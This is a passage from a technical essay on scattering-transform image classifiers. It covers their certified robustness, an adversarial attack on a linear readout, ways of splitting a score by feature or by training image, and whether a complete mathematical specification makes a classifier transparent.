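*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that this kind of guarantee cannot be improved if L is all we know about the classifier. For scattering, we also know that a small shift, such as moving a striped shirt by two pixels, changes the features only slightly even when it changes the pixel values a great deal. The true radius in the direction of such a shift can therefore be much larger than the guaranteed one.

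The radius is a length in pixel space, and it covers smaller changes than its size suggests. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in the usual 256 brightness levels, changing every value by one level is a perturbation of length 0.22 for a CIFAR image and 1.5 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet image.

### Logarithms, rescaling and large weights

Practical classifiers rarely apply the readout directly to the scattering coefficients. Oyallon and Mallat wrote in 2014 that their transform avoids the instabilities of AlexNet because it is contractive, but their classifier also takes the logarithm of every coefficient, which is steep near zero. Raising a coefficient from 0.001 to 0.002 changes its logarithm by 0.69, nearly 700 times the change in the coefficient. This amplification grows without limit as coefficients approach zero, so a plain logarithm leaves the bound without a finite constant. Adding a constant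 a to each coefficient first, as Singh and Kingsbury do, limits the amplification to a factor of 1/a.

Standardisation has a milder effect on the bound. Oyallon and colleagues standardised the coefficients for their ImageNet networks, using means and variances from the whole dataset. Dividing a coefficient by its standard deviation σ is equivalent to dividing its weight by σ, so a weight of 0.5 on a coefficient with σ = 0.01 counts as 50 in the bound. The effect is largest for second-order coefficients because they are small.

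Multiplying all the weights by ten also multiplies the lead by ten, so large weights alone do not shrink the radius. It shrinks when the readout needs large weights to produce a small lead, for instance when it subtracts two nearly equal coefficients. Ordinary training does little to prevent this. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, a network trained without regard to the margin can give certified radii that are correct but close to zero.

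The argument for a guaranteed radius applies to some other fixed features but not all. A Gaussian kernel of width σ on top of scattering features stretches distances by at most 1/σ, so a Gaussian SVM also has a guaranteed radius. The ReLU step of the CNN-GP kernel is non-expansive too, and the norm of the readout's infinite-dimensional weight vector is √(αᵀKα), which is easy to compute. The tangent kernel has no such guarantee because of its sharp peak. For a single layer, two inputs 0.01 radians apart have feature vectors 0.056 apart, a stretch of 5.6, and at 0.0001 radians the stretch is 56. Whitening stretches directions in which the data vary little, which weakens the bound for the most accurate kernels. SimplePatch's codes jump from 0 to 1, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

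### An adversarial test

Oyallon and colleagues attacked a linear classifier on scattering features of ImageNet photographs. Its top-1 accuracy was 17.4%, well below the 26% to 27% that Zarka and colleagues later reached. For the attack, they computed the gradient towards a chosen wrong class, moved every pixel value by the same small amount ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, and searched for the smallest ε that changed the prediction.

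In the published example, the classifier labels a photograph "tiger cat" with probability 0.35. After a change with ε = 0.15, which must be magnified to be seen clearly, it labels the photograph "magnetic compass" with probability 0.02. Oyallon and colleagues conclude that a non-expansive transform is not enough for robustness when the readout is linear, and suggest that a nonlinear classifier designed to resist noise might help.

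The attack is consistent with the guarantee, because changing all 150,528 values of an image by 0.15 is a perturbation of length 58, so the attack would be possible even if the guaranteed radius were 50. But the attack shows that the earlier claim about AlexNet's instabilities was too strong. The experiment gives no success rate, no typical perturbation size and no comparison with a trained network under the same attack, so it is unclear whether scattering makes a linear classifier any harder to fool.

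### What the features contain

The reconstructions by Oyallon and colleagues, described earlier, show which information the transform preserves. The search recovers photographs well for J up to 4, although it is not guaranteed to end at the original.

The failed reconstructions are more informative than the successful ones. With J = 5 or 6, parts of the reconstructed image are blurred or in the wrong place, but its coefficients are almost exactly the same as the photograph's, so a readout could hardly distinguish the two. From J = 7 on, only some textures survive and the colours no longer line up.

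Losing the arrangement can be an advantage for textures. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* averages each coefficient over the whole image, then searches for a new image with the same averages and colour correlations. The results resemble the original material without copying its layout, although the comparison is by eye and comes after a final adjustment of the brightness histogram.

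Cotter and Kingsbury looked at individual channels instead. Their transform had 243 channels, and for each one they took the nine ImageNet validation images with the strongest response. They kept a single coefficient, set the rest to zero and ran the transform backwards. The modulus has no inverse, so they stored the phases during the forward pass and restored them during the backward pass. The resulting pictures therefore depend on the photograph as well as the coefficient.

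Many second-order channels respond to checkerboards and rippled edges, unlike those of a trained network. Because the filters are fixed, we can explain these responses from the directions of the wavelets. Checkerboards appear when the two wavelets in a chain point in very different directions, such as 15° and 105°. When both point the same way, the channel responds mostly to plain edges. For a trained filter, researchers would first have to discover such an explanation.

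Knowing the cause also helped Cotter and Kingsbury find a possible fix. They used a few hand-chosen weights to combine the complex responses at neighbouring angles before taking the modulus, which produced channels that respond to corners. They left classification tests of these filters to a later paper.

### Splitting a score by feature

A linear readout adds up its evidence, so the lead of class c over class d splits exactly:

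m_d(x) = b_c − b_d + Σ_i v_i Φ_i(x), with v = w_c − w_d.

For scattering features, each index i stands for a colour channel, a position and a chain of wavelets with known scales and angles. A CIFAR image with J = 2 has 15,552 terms. Summing them at each position gives an 8 × 8 map of the evidence. Summing them by scale or angle instead shows, for example, how much of the lead "lorry" has over "frog" comes from fine horizontal structure.

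Splitting one class's lead over another into contributions is safer than splitting a single score. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes all the scores equally without changing any prediction, so a single score's contributions are partly arbitrary. Contributions to either also depend on the zero point. A term measures a pattern's effect relative to its absence if the coefficients are raw, and relative to the average image if they are standardised.

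Correlated features, such as scattering coefficients, cause more trouble because a small change in the data can change their weights drastically. The table shows this for an exact fit to two training images with features (1, 1) and (2, 2.1). The first image's target value is fixed at 1, and the second's varies.

| Second target | Weights | Score of a new image (1.5, 1.55) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | (1, 0) | 1.50 |
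| 2.1 | (0, 1) | 1.55 |
| 2.2 | (−1, 2) | 1.60 |

The pairs of weights give almost the same prediction but different explanations for it. In the first row all the evidence comes from feature 1, in the second it all comes from feature 2, and in the third feature 1 counts against the class. The last pair of weights is also more than twice as long as the others, which reduces the guaranteed radius.

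A penalty on large weights would make the two features' weights about equal. The weights would be more stable, but their equality would come from the penalty and not from the images. The combined contribution of correlated features is more reliable than their individual contributions, since the two weights sum to 1 in every row. A statement about all fine-scale coefficients in one corner of the image is therefore safer than one about a single coefficient.

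Oyallon and Mallat's feature selection removes the correlations between features, but each new feature mixes several original coefficients. The score of their Gaussian SVM also can't be split exactly into a contribution from each feature, because it isn't a sum over features as a linear classifier's score is.

### Splitting a score by training image

Kernel regression splits the score differently, into one term αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) for each training image. In the staircase example, the new image's score of 1.8 is the sum of 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 from the staircase and −0.4 × 6 = −2.4 from the fence.

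Measuring the effect of having the fence in the training set requires removing it and fitting again, because the weights are solved together and removing one image changes the weights of all the others. Without the fence, the staircase's weight becomes 1/5 and the new image scores 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. The score goes down, although subtracting the fence's contribution of −2.4 would have raised it.

The size of a weight can mislead too. Rearranging the linear system (K + λI)α = y gives

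αᵢ = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) / λ

for any λ above zero. A training image's weight is proportional to the error that remains on it after fitting. The images with the largest weights are therefore the ones that the classifier fits worst, such as mislabelled or unusual pictures, and not typical members of their class. This is handy for finding faulty labels but less so for explaining a prediction by example.

The split also doesn't explain why the kernel rates two images as similar. A convolutional kernel reduces about a million comparisons between positions to one number, and a reader can't tell from a high value whether two photographs match because of an animal or a lawn. With 50,000 training images, a score may also be the small amount left after thousands of positive and negative terms nearly cancel.

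### Scattering as a baseline for uncertainty

In March 2026, Fichera and colleagues proposed their combination of scattering and a Gaussian process as a counterpart, for images, to linear regression for tables. The Gaussian process predicts the same value as kernel regression and adds a variance,

k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹kₓ,

where kₓ lists the similarities of x to the training images. The variance is large when an image resembles none of them. Fichera and colleagues argue that fixed features help here because they cannot overfit the training images.

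They tested this on three regression tasks in which the test images come from a different source than the training images. The first task is to count the pixels of a skin lesion, with training images from Austria and test images from Australia. The second is to count the pixels of cell nuclei in tissue images from two institutions, and the third is the wealth-mapping task mentioned earlier, which uses satellite images of African countries. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of Gaussian process to features from two families of frozen trained networks, ConvNeXt and DINOv2. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) with the full training sets.

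| Task | Constant guess | Scattering | ConvNeXt, small | ConvNeXt, large | DINOv2, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (pixels) | 817 | 540 | 515 | 556 | 687 |
| Cell nuclei (pixels) | 623 | 375 | 451 | 481 | 392 |
| Wealth index | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Scattering is among the best on the medical images and the worst of the four at predicting wealth, though its uncertainty estimates there are about as well calibrated as the others. On skin lesions, its prediction intervals are narrower than those of the large ConvNeXt and vary more from image to image, so they are more useful for identifying which predictions to distrust.

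Most of the benefit seems to come from the Gaussian process rather than the fixed formula. With 1,000 training images, an ensemble of five networks trained from pixels was far too confident. On cell nuclei, its negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident errors, was 11.0, compared with 0.82 for scattering and 0.84 to 0.96 for the frozen networks. In a separate test on skin lesions, Fichera and colleagues kept the scattering features but replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of small networks. The typical error fell slightly, from 543 to 512 pixels, but the negative log-likelihood rose from 1.34 to 18.6, so fixed features alone do not prevent overconfidence.

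The baseline also requires some manual choices. The linear kernel, the simplest, was often numerically unstable. In theory one can choose the other settings by how well the model explains the training data, but this favoured flexible kernels that did worse on the new source. In the tests with 1,000 images, the reported results are for each method's best configuration, which may give scattering an advantage because it had more settings to choose from.

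### A known algorithm as a reference point

It is hard to say what a trained network computes, partly because there is usually nothing definite to compare it with. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, from October 2026, uses the scattering transform for this comparison. For a texture, averaging a scattering coefficient over one image estimates a property of the material itself. The study builds a convolutional network whose starting weights compute the scattering transform exactly, then trains it on labelled images with a penalty λ that limits how far the weights can move. Training can change the wavelets and create links between channels, which start at zero.

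The table gives test accuracy after training on all the training data in each of four datasets: described textures (DTD), satellite images (EuroSAT), close-ups of surfaces (SuroTex) and materials in everyday photographs (MINC-2500). The last column gives results for Zarka, Guth and Mallat's design, which has fixed wavelets and learned mixing.

| Dataset | Fixed scattering | Trained from scattering, λ = 0 | Trained from scattering, λ = 1 | Same network, random start | Fixed wavelets, learned mixing |
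|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | 35.4% | 43.3% | 40.8% | 34.1% | 21.9% |
| EuroSAT | 87.1% | 94.5% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| SuroTex | 94.6% | 98.9% | 97.6% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| MINC-2500 | 40.6% | 57.2% | 50.0% | 55.4% | 69.6% |

Starting a network from scattering helps most when labels are scarce. With 0.5% of the EuroSAT training images, the network reaches 64.8% accuracy, compared with 45.4% from a random start and 27.8% for fixed scattering.

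The study then checks whether the trained filters are still wavelets. A wavelet's values must sum to zero. The filters of the randomly initialized network clearly fail this test, while the typical filter of the network initialized from scattering comes much closer to passing. The study also matches each trained filter to its closest Morlet wavelet. The angles, frequencies and widths of these matches hardly differ from their starting values with λ = 1, but with λ = 0 they shift considerably on every dataset except EuroSAT.

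One can test whether such a network approximately computes these wavelet statistics, and measure how closely. The checks cover the filters but don't explain what the new links between channels compute. Keeping the network close to the known algorithm also lowers its accuracy, by 1 to 3 points on the first three datasets and by 7 on MINC-2500, the least texture-like of the four. On MINC-2500, the design with learned mixing is 12 points more accurate than even the unrestricted network.

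## Does a complete mathematical specification make a classifier transparent?

A complete specification lets other people reproduce a classifier. For scattering features, it also explains what each feature measures, which published weights don't do for a trained network. But it doesn't explain how the fitted classifier tells a frog from a lorry, because that information is in a readout with too many weights for anyone to follow. Whether the classifier counts as transparent depends on which of several definitions is used.

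### Definitions of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three meanings of "transparent". A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand its training procedure, for instance because they can prove that training reaches a unique solution. Linear models are algorithmically transparent, unlike deep networks in general.

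Later writers often give algorithmic transparency a weaker meaning. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) counts a model as transparent in this sense if the user can inspect it through mathematical analysis, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines the term as an open mathematical process from input to output. Any classifier with a published formula and weights meets these definitions, including the largest trained networks. A complete specification is therefore enough to make a classifier transparent in this weaker sense, but the term then means little more than that the specification has been published.

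In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data used. Having one does not guarantee the others. Machine learning involves at least two algorithms, the training algorithm and the one it produces, and functional transparency can refer to either. A person who has the weights can trace a network's response to a photograph neuron by neuron. Creel argues that this isn't functional transparency, because the trace does not show why the network gets the answer right or how much each neuron contributed.

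*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or follows the known structure of its domain. A black box can be a secret formula or one too complicated for anyone to comprehend, so publishing the formula removes only the secrecy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adds that the constraints should make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand, and that they differ between domains.

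All of these definitions depend partly on the observer. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that opacity can be a property of a system or of a person's situation. An engineer who works with wavelets can interpret a coefficient that means nothing to a doctor. Creel deals with this by considering only skilled builders and users, and the verdicts below apply to the same group.

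### How large is the fitted part?

*Scaling the Scattering Transform* (Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko, 2017) describes a CIFAR-10 image by the 15,552 scattering features counted earlier. A linear readout for ten classes has 155,520 weights and ten offsets. At one multiplication per second, a person would need 43 hours to compute the ten scores for one image from its features. Lipton accepts that "reasonable time" is vague, but only within a few orders of magnitude, because human capacity is limited.

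ResNet-20, a small trained network with roughly 270,000 parameters, is not much larger than a scattering classifier for CIFAR-10 and is far more accurate. On ImageNet, the scattering classifier of Zarka, Guth and Mallat has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-18. Parameter counts therefore give no reason to call scattering more transparent than a ResNet. Lipton argues more generally that a linear model with very many inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

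The other fixed features need even larger fitted parts. Daniely and colleagues drew a million random features, which require ten million weights for ten classes. The CNTK has no explicit list of features, but kernel regression with it on CIFAR-10 has 500,000 coefficients, one for each training image and class. Although the kernel's formula fits on half a page, the fitted classifier also needs all the training images, or 154 million pixel values, to make any prediction. Classifying one new image requires filling 50,000 tables of about a million entries each, for every layer.

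### Verdicts

The table applies the definitions to each kind of feature with a linear readout or kernel regression. Algorithmic transparency has Lipton's original meaning.

| Kind of transparency | Scattering | Random features | CNTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatable (Lipton) | no | no | no |
| Decomposable (Lipton) | features mostly, weights barely | no | training images yes, similarities no |
| Algorithmic (Lipton) | yes | yes | yes |
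| Functional (Creel) | training yes, fitted rule in part | training yes, fitted rule no | training yes, fitted rule no |
| Structural (Creel) | yes | yes | yes |
| Run (Creel) | needs a record of software and data | also needs the seed and the random number generator | also needs the numerical precision |
| Constrained to be understandable (Rudin) | in part | no | barely |

Algorithmic transparency is the kind of transparency that fixed-feature classifiers achieve most clearly, but only the simpler ones, with linear readouts, achieve it. With a penalty on large weights, the convex problem of fitting a linear readout has a unique solution. The best scattering results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet come from readouts with hidden layers, whose training has no such guarantee. The classifiers that reach those accuracies therefore lack the algorithmic transparency of a linear readout.

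Decomposability is harder to judge. A second-order scattering coefficient can be described in words, such as "how much the strength of fine vertical edges varies from left to right near this point, in the red channel", but people don't normally describe frogs or lorries that way. Lipton argues that linear models often need heavily engineered features to match deep networks, and so lose their decomposability, while deep networks start from pixels that anyone can understand. Wavelet coefficients are harder to understand than pixels but easier than opaque engineered features. Their weights are harder to interpret. Lipton gives the example of a model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age. Scattering coefficients are strongly correlated, so their weights have the same problem.

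The CNTK is arguably decomposable because its predictions refer to actual photographs. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* counts nearest-neighbour classifiers as algorithmically transparent because they follow a clear procedure of finding the most similar example and copying its label. Kernel regression looks similar, but every score combines all 50,000 photographs, so no single photograph explains a prediction.

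A complete formula doesn't guarantee run transparency, because programs that implement the same formula can give different results. Creel describes two cosmology packages, CLASS and CAMB, that implement the same model. Scientists discovered coding errors in this software, which their whole field was using, only when they compared the two packages' outputs. Fixed-feature classifiers can also vary between implementations. A seed produces the same random filters only with the same random number generator, and the rounding errors that Lee and colleagues found in 32-bit arithmetic can give two people different classifiers from the same kernel formula.

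By Rudin's 2018 wording, scattering does fairly well, because its stability under small deformations reflects structural knowledge about images. The CNTK has some of this structure too, since it compares small patches and can average over shifts. But nothing constrains the readout to be understandable. For natural photographs, Rudin and colleagues recommend neural networks that compare an image with stored cases or keep different concepts in separate units, and they cite several that lose no accuracy. These networks learn their features, so if Rudin and colleagues are right, learning features under a suitable constraint can make a classifier easier to understand than fixing them does.

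### Mallat's case for scattering

Mallat's programme gives the best reasons for calling scattering transparent. *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks* (Mallat, 2016) begins with what a feature map has to do. It has to reduce the variation among images of the same class (contraction) and keep the feature vectors of any two images from different classes at least some distance ε apart (separation). It should also turn shifts and small deformations, which rarely change the class, into changes that a linear readout can cancel.

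Each operation in the scattering transform has a purpose. The wavelets, modulus and averaging limit the effect of shifts and small deformations, and the second-order coefficients recover some of the information that averaging removes.

The complete specification of a scattering transform is an advantage over a trained network. The wavelet formula, the three orders of coefficients and a few settings define the whole feature map, and the theorems about it hold for every image, including images unlike any in the training set. With a trained network, researchers look for structure in the filters after training. Mallat suggests that the layers of such networks handle larger and larger groups of transformations, but he calls these groups a "mathematical ghost" behind the filters because training never computes them.

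The theorems explain contraction much better than separation, though, and accuracy depends on both. Mallat calls his account "only a framework" and lists approximation theorems and measures of complexity among the things it still lacks.

### Why a specification is not enough

A trained network with published weights has a complete specification too. Anyone can download ResNet-18 and compute its scores for a photograph. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* notes that the forward computation of a trained network is completely specified mathematically, but it is often hard to understand how the parameters produce a decision.

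Creel argues that a long enough program stays opaque in practice, although a person could check every step in principle, because checking them all would take more than a lifetime. Even a finished check might not reveal how the steps work together.

The length of a classifier's specification is the wrong test of its transparency. Scattering has a short specification, while a trained ResNet-18 takes 11.7 million numbers to specify. But an untrained ResNet-18, whose features are random, can be specified in one line that gives the architecture, the weight distribution, the generator and the seed. That line is shorter than the definition of the scattering transform, yet it does not show what any filter responds to. Even a trained network has a short specification if a training script, a seed and the name of a public dataset count as one.

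Changing the seed replaces every random feature, but if there are enough of them, the predictions stay almost the same. The predictions therefore depend on the kernel that the features approximate, and no individual feature explains them. The scattering specification is transparent only in that a reader can see from the formula what a given coefficient measures, such as fine vertical edges near the top left corner.

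### Does it matter that the rule came first?

Defenders of fixed features can also argue that a rule set before anyone has seen the data is different in kind from a rule found by training. One practical difference is where the classifier can learn shortcuts. If most horses in the training photographs stand on grass, a trained network may develop grass detectors in any of its layers and use them to recognise horses. A scattering classifier can learn the same shortcut only in its readout, as large weights on coefficients that respond to grassy texture, so anyone looking for shortcuts can look there. The same is true of classifiers that use patches of training images as filters, since the patches contain no labels.

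Rudin and colleagues make a similar distinction in a footnote. They exempt from their principles any formula that does not depend on the data, because computing it is not machine learning. By that standard, the scattering transform is exempt and only the readout is in dispute.

However, the argument supports less than it seems to. Random features are also fixed before the data is seen, so fixing a feature in advance cannot be what gives it meaning. And although a shortcut must be somewhere among the 155,520 correlated weights, it is still hard to find.

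### Meaningful features in an unreadable sum

Another defence is that the individual coefficients mean something even if their weighted sum is hard to follow. How much this helps depends on the images. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* assumes that a large enough image of a texture is representative of the material, so a scattering coefficient can describe the material itself. If linen has strong fine horizontal and vertical structure and sand does not, the weight on a coefficient that measures this structure is easy to explain.

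A photograph of a frog does not fit this assumption. The frog occupies one part of the image and the background differs from picture to picture, so a coefficient near the left edge may measure a leg in one image and a leaf in the next. The coefficient has the same formula for textures and for photographs like this, but it measures a property of the class only for textures. What a feature means therefore depends partly on assumptions about the data, which a specification of the classifier does not include.

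### Would a sparse readout help?

If a classifier is hard to understand because it has too many weights, one remedy is to keep only a few. Rudin cites the old estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two, and recommends sparse models for structured data such as tables. For photographs, Rudin and colleagues say that sparsity is generally not part of interpretability, and doubt that using only a few pixels would make an image classifier interpretable to anyone. A handful of wavelet coefficients at fixed positions would have a similar weakness, since each covers a small window and an object can easily fall outside it. Rudin and colleagues also say that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy somewhat, especially in very small models.

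On CIFAR-10, Oyallon and Mallat's feature selection keeps at most 2,000 of the 19,632 coefficients, and accuracy rises slightly. So about nine-tenths of the coefficients are unnecessary once the labels have guided the choice. But Oyallon and Mallat compare the selection step to a fully connected network layer, and they classify the selected features with a Gaussian SVM, not a linear one.

They do not report the accuracy of a linear readout on the selected features, so how much accuracy a sparse linear readout on scattering would lose is an open question. The loss is probably several points, because even with all the plain scattering features, the linear readout of Zarka, Guth and Mallat was 8 points less accurate than a Gaussian SVM. With 2,000 features and ten classes, the sparse readout would still have up to 20,000 weights. A readout small enough for a person to keep in mind would have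 to be hundreds of times smaller, and it would almost certainly lose much more accuracy.

Sparse explanations become more accurate when the features can adapt. Zarka and colleagues required the weights in their sparse codes to be positive so that each dictionary column could be interpreted as a feature selected by the code. The codes nearly doubled the accuracy of a linear readout on ImageNet, but their dictionary is learned from labels. They are also long, with about 80 active entries at each of 196 positions, or some 15,700 for one photograph.

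Another compromise is to add a few learned mixing layers on top of scattering features. Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko trained three such layers on ImageNet, then used a linear SVM to classify Caltech-101 images from the output of each layer. Accuracy was 62.8% on plain scattering features, 76.5% after one learned layer and 82.9% after all three. Two-thirds of the improvement comes from the first layer, whose weights they could also partly explain as learned insensitivity to small rotations. A little learning on top of meaningful features can stay partly readable, though this is a single example.

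### Model class, fitted model and single decision

People who disagree about whether these classifiers are transparent may be trying to understand different things: the properties of the model class, which hold whatever weights training produces; the fitted model, with the weights learned from one training set; or a single decision, such as why the classifier labelled a photograph a lorry.

| Classifier | Model class | Fitted model | Single decision |
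|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering, linear readout | well understood | features yes, readout mostly no | exact split by place, scale and angle |
| Random features, linear readout | well understood through the kernel | mostly no | exact split into terms that mean little |
| CNTK, kernel regression | well understood | mostly no | exact split by training image |
| Trained network | partly understood | mostly no | mostly approximate |

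Fixed features help most with understanding the model class. Theorems about scattering describe which changes to an image have little effect on the features. For random features and the CNTK, researchers can tell from the kernel which patterns the classifier will learn from few examples and which will take many. Why convolution helps and how error falls with more data are much easier to work out from a kernel than from a trained network.

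The advantage in transparency is smaller for the fitted model. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* calls the interpretation of scattering features "specific", because every number in the filters has a known role. The readout has only a "generic" interpretation, that it computes a weighted sum, which is true whatever its weights are. The study says that a network that starts as an exact scattering transform is fully interpretable, but this applies only to the features, since the linear layer on top still has to be fitted. Someone auditing a random-feature or CNTK classifier would have to probe it with test images, much as they would a trained network.

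A person who wants to contest a decision cares about that particular decision. The linear readout helps here because its contributions add up exactly to the score. Rudin criticises the heat maps often used to explain trained networks, and shows that the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same because both highlight the animal's edges. A map of scattering contributions uses each class's own weights, so it separates evidence for a husky from evidence for a flute. However, it still shows where the evidence is more clearly than why that pattern of edges should count as a husky.

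Understanding one decision also reveals little about the next. Creel warns that a few paths through a program may be easy to follow while the rest are not, so one transparent prediction does not make the whole model transparent. Someone could study the contributions to a scattering classifier's correct decisions on a hundred lorries and still not know how the same weights will classify a photograph of a bus.
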